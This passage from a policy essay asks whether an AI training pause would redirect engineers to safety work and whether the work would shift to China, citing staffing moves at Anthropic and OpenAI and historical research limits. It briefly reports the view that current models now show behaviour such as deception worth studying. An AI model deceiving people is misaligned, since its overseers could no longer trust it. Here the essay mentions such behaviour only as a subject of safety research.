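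An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that the agency would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. Myers calls this a qualitatively small difference. The estimate implies a starting amount of about $330,000 a year, close to the size of an ordinary NIH project grant at the time. The 2020 version adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

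An AI company could probably redirect its staff for less money than it took to redirect the scientists Myers studied. Those scientists could turn down the new topic and continue their own work, whereas a pause would stop the work engineers were already doing. When American federal programs shrank, university researchers moved toward what private funders wanted without being offered four times the money. Companies can also reassign people, although those who dislike the assignment can resign.

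Researchers who switched fields during a pause would still need time to learn a new subject. American mathematicians who changed fields after Soviet mathematicians arrived took longer to finish their next paper. Some AI engineers would have little to learn before moving to safety research, because the methods that train a model to write better code also train it to refuse dangerous requests. An expert in making chips run faster would have more to learn before contributing to research on what happens inside a model.

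Anthropic provides the only figures from 2026. Rojas reports that over the preceding months it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work indefinitely, and that with the November delay it began moving more than 100 others. They came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that advance the capabilities of its models. Their new projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Only part of this is research into making models safe, since guarding the files that contain a model is closer to ordinary computer security. The company expects its smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time.

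OpenAI has published less detail. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, attributes the company's August slowdown to security and alignment concerns, and Heath reports a shift of resources toward safety, but neither gives the number of people who moved. A month earlier, OpenAI's head of safety left and the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. The merger could bring safety staff closer to the people who train the models, or leave them with less independence. Either way, a promise to redirect researchers means little unless outsiders can check how many moved and for how long.

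The extra people would at least have something to study. When the first calls for a pause came in 2023, Amodei thought the obvious objection was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so researchers had little dangerous behavior to examine. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

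### Would the work move to China?

The fear about an AI pause is that Chinese companies would keep working while American ones stopped, and would take the lead with the staff they already have. Few people expect American engineers to emigrate to China in large numbers.

Amodei rejects a pause chiefly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His reasons apply most strongly to a company or country that stops alone. He argues that Anthropic influences its rivals by example and has more influence when it is ahead. A company that stopped would lose most of that influence. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley illustrates this with invented numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when a careful company builds it quickly, but only 60 percent when somebody else does, the careful company makes things worse by stopping alone.

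The argument is valid, but it depends on numbers that nobody can measure. It also leaves out a drawback that Amodei himself admits: a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", in which case raising others to them does too little good to justify a faster race. And the argument doesn't apply if everyone agrees to stop. Amodei doubts that such an agreement is feasible because it would be hard to verify that authoritarian governments were complying. Even among companies in democratic countries, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help.

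Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown needed. The United States therefore can't gain enough time alone, however carefully it uses its lead, and an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland wants an early American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about the talks.

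Amodei's figures partly support this argument. He hopes for an extra year or two, but puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China did not also slow down, it would catch up before that extra time was over. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls might lengthen the lead, and Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy. It is uncertain whether the lead would then reach two years.

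Lifland's case is weakest on the signal a pause would send to other countries. Rivals have tended to treat another country's restraint as an opportunity, as scientists in China, India and Brazil did when the United States limited stem cell research. Japan's computer program led the United States, Britain and the European Community to spend more on AI. But in neither case did anyone offer to stop if the other side did. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which at least gives the two governments a starting point.

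The seven cases support the fear that research will move elsewhere when a limit binds only one funder or one country. Donors and states paid for stem cell research that the federal government would not fund, and particle physicists took their work to Europe. None of the cases involved a verified worldwide limit. The closest were the moratoriums that biologists declared on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on bird flu experiments in 2012, which applied across borders but relied on trust. They also covered small research communities whose members mostly expected to resume the work.

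The stem cell limits suggest that the most directly restricted work is the most likely to move abroad. In that case it was the making of new cell lines, which showed the clearest move, though only for a few years. Under an American pause on large training runs, those runs would be the most likely to go. But they also need the most chips, so export controls would obstruct the move, an obstacle that stem cell research did not face.
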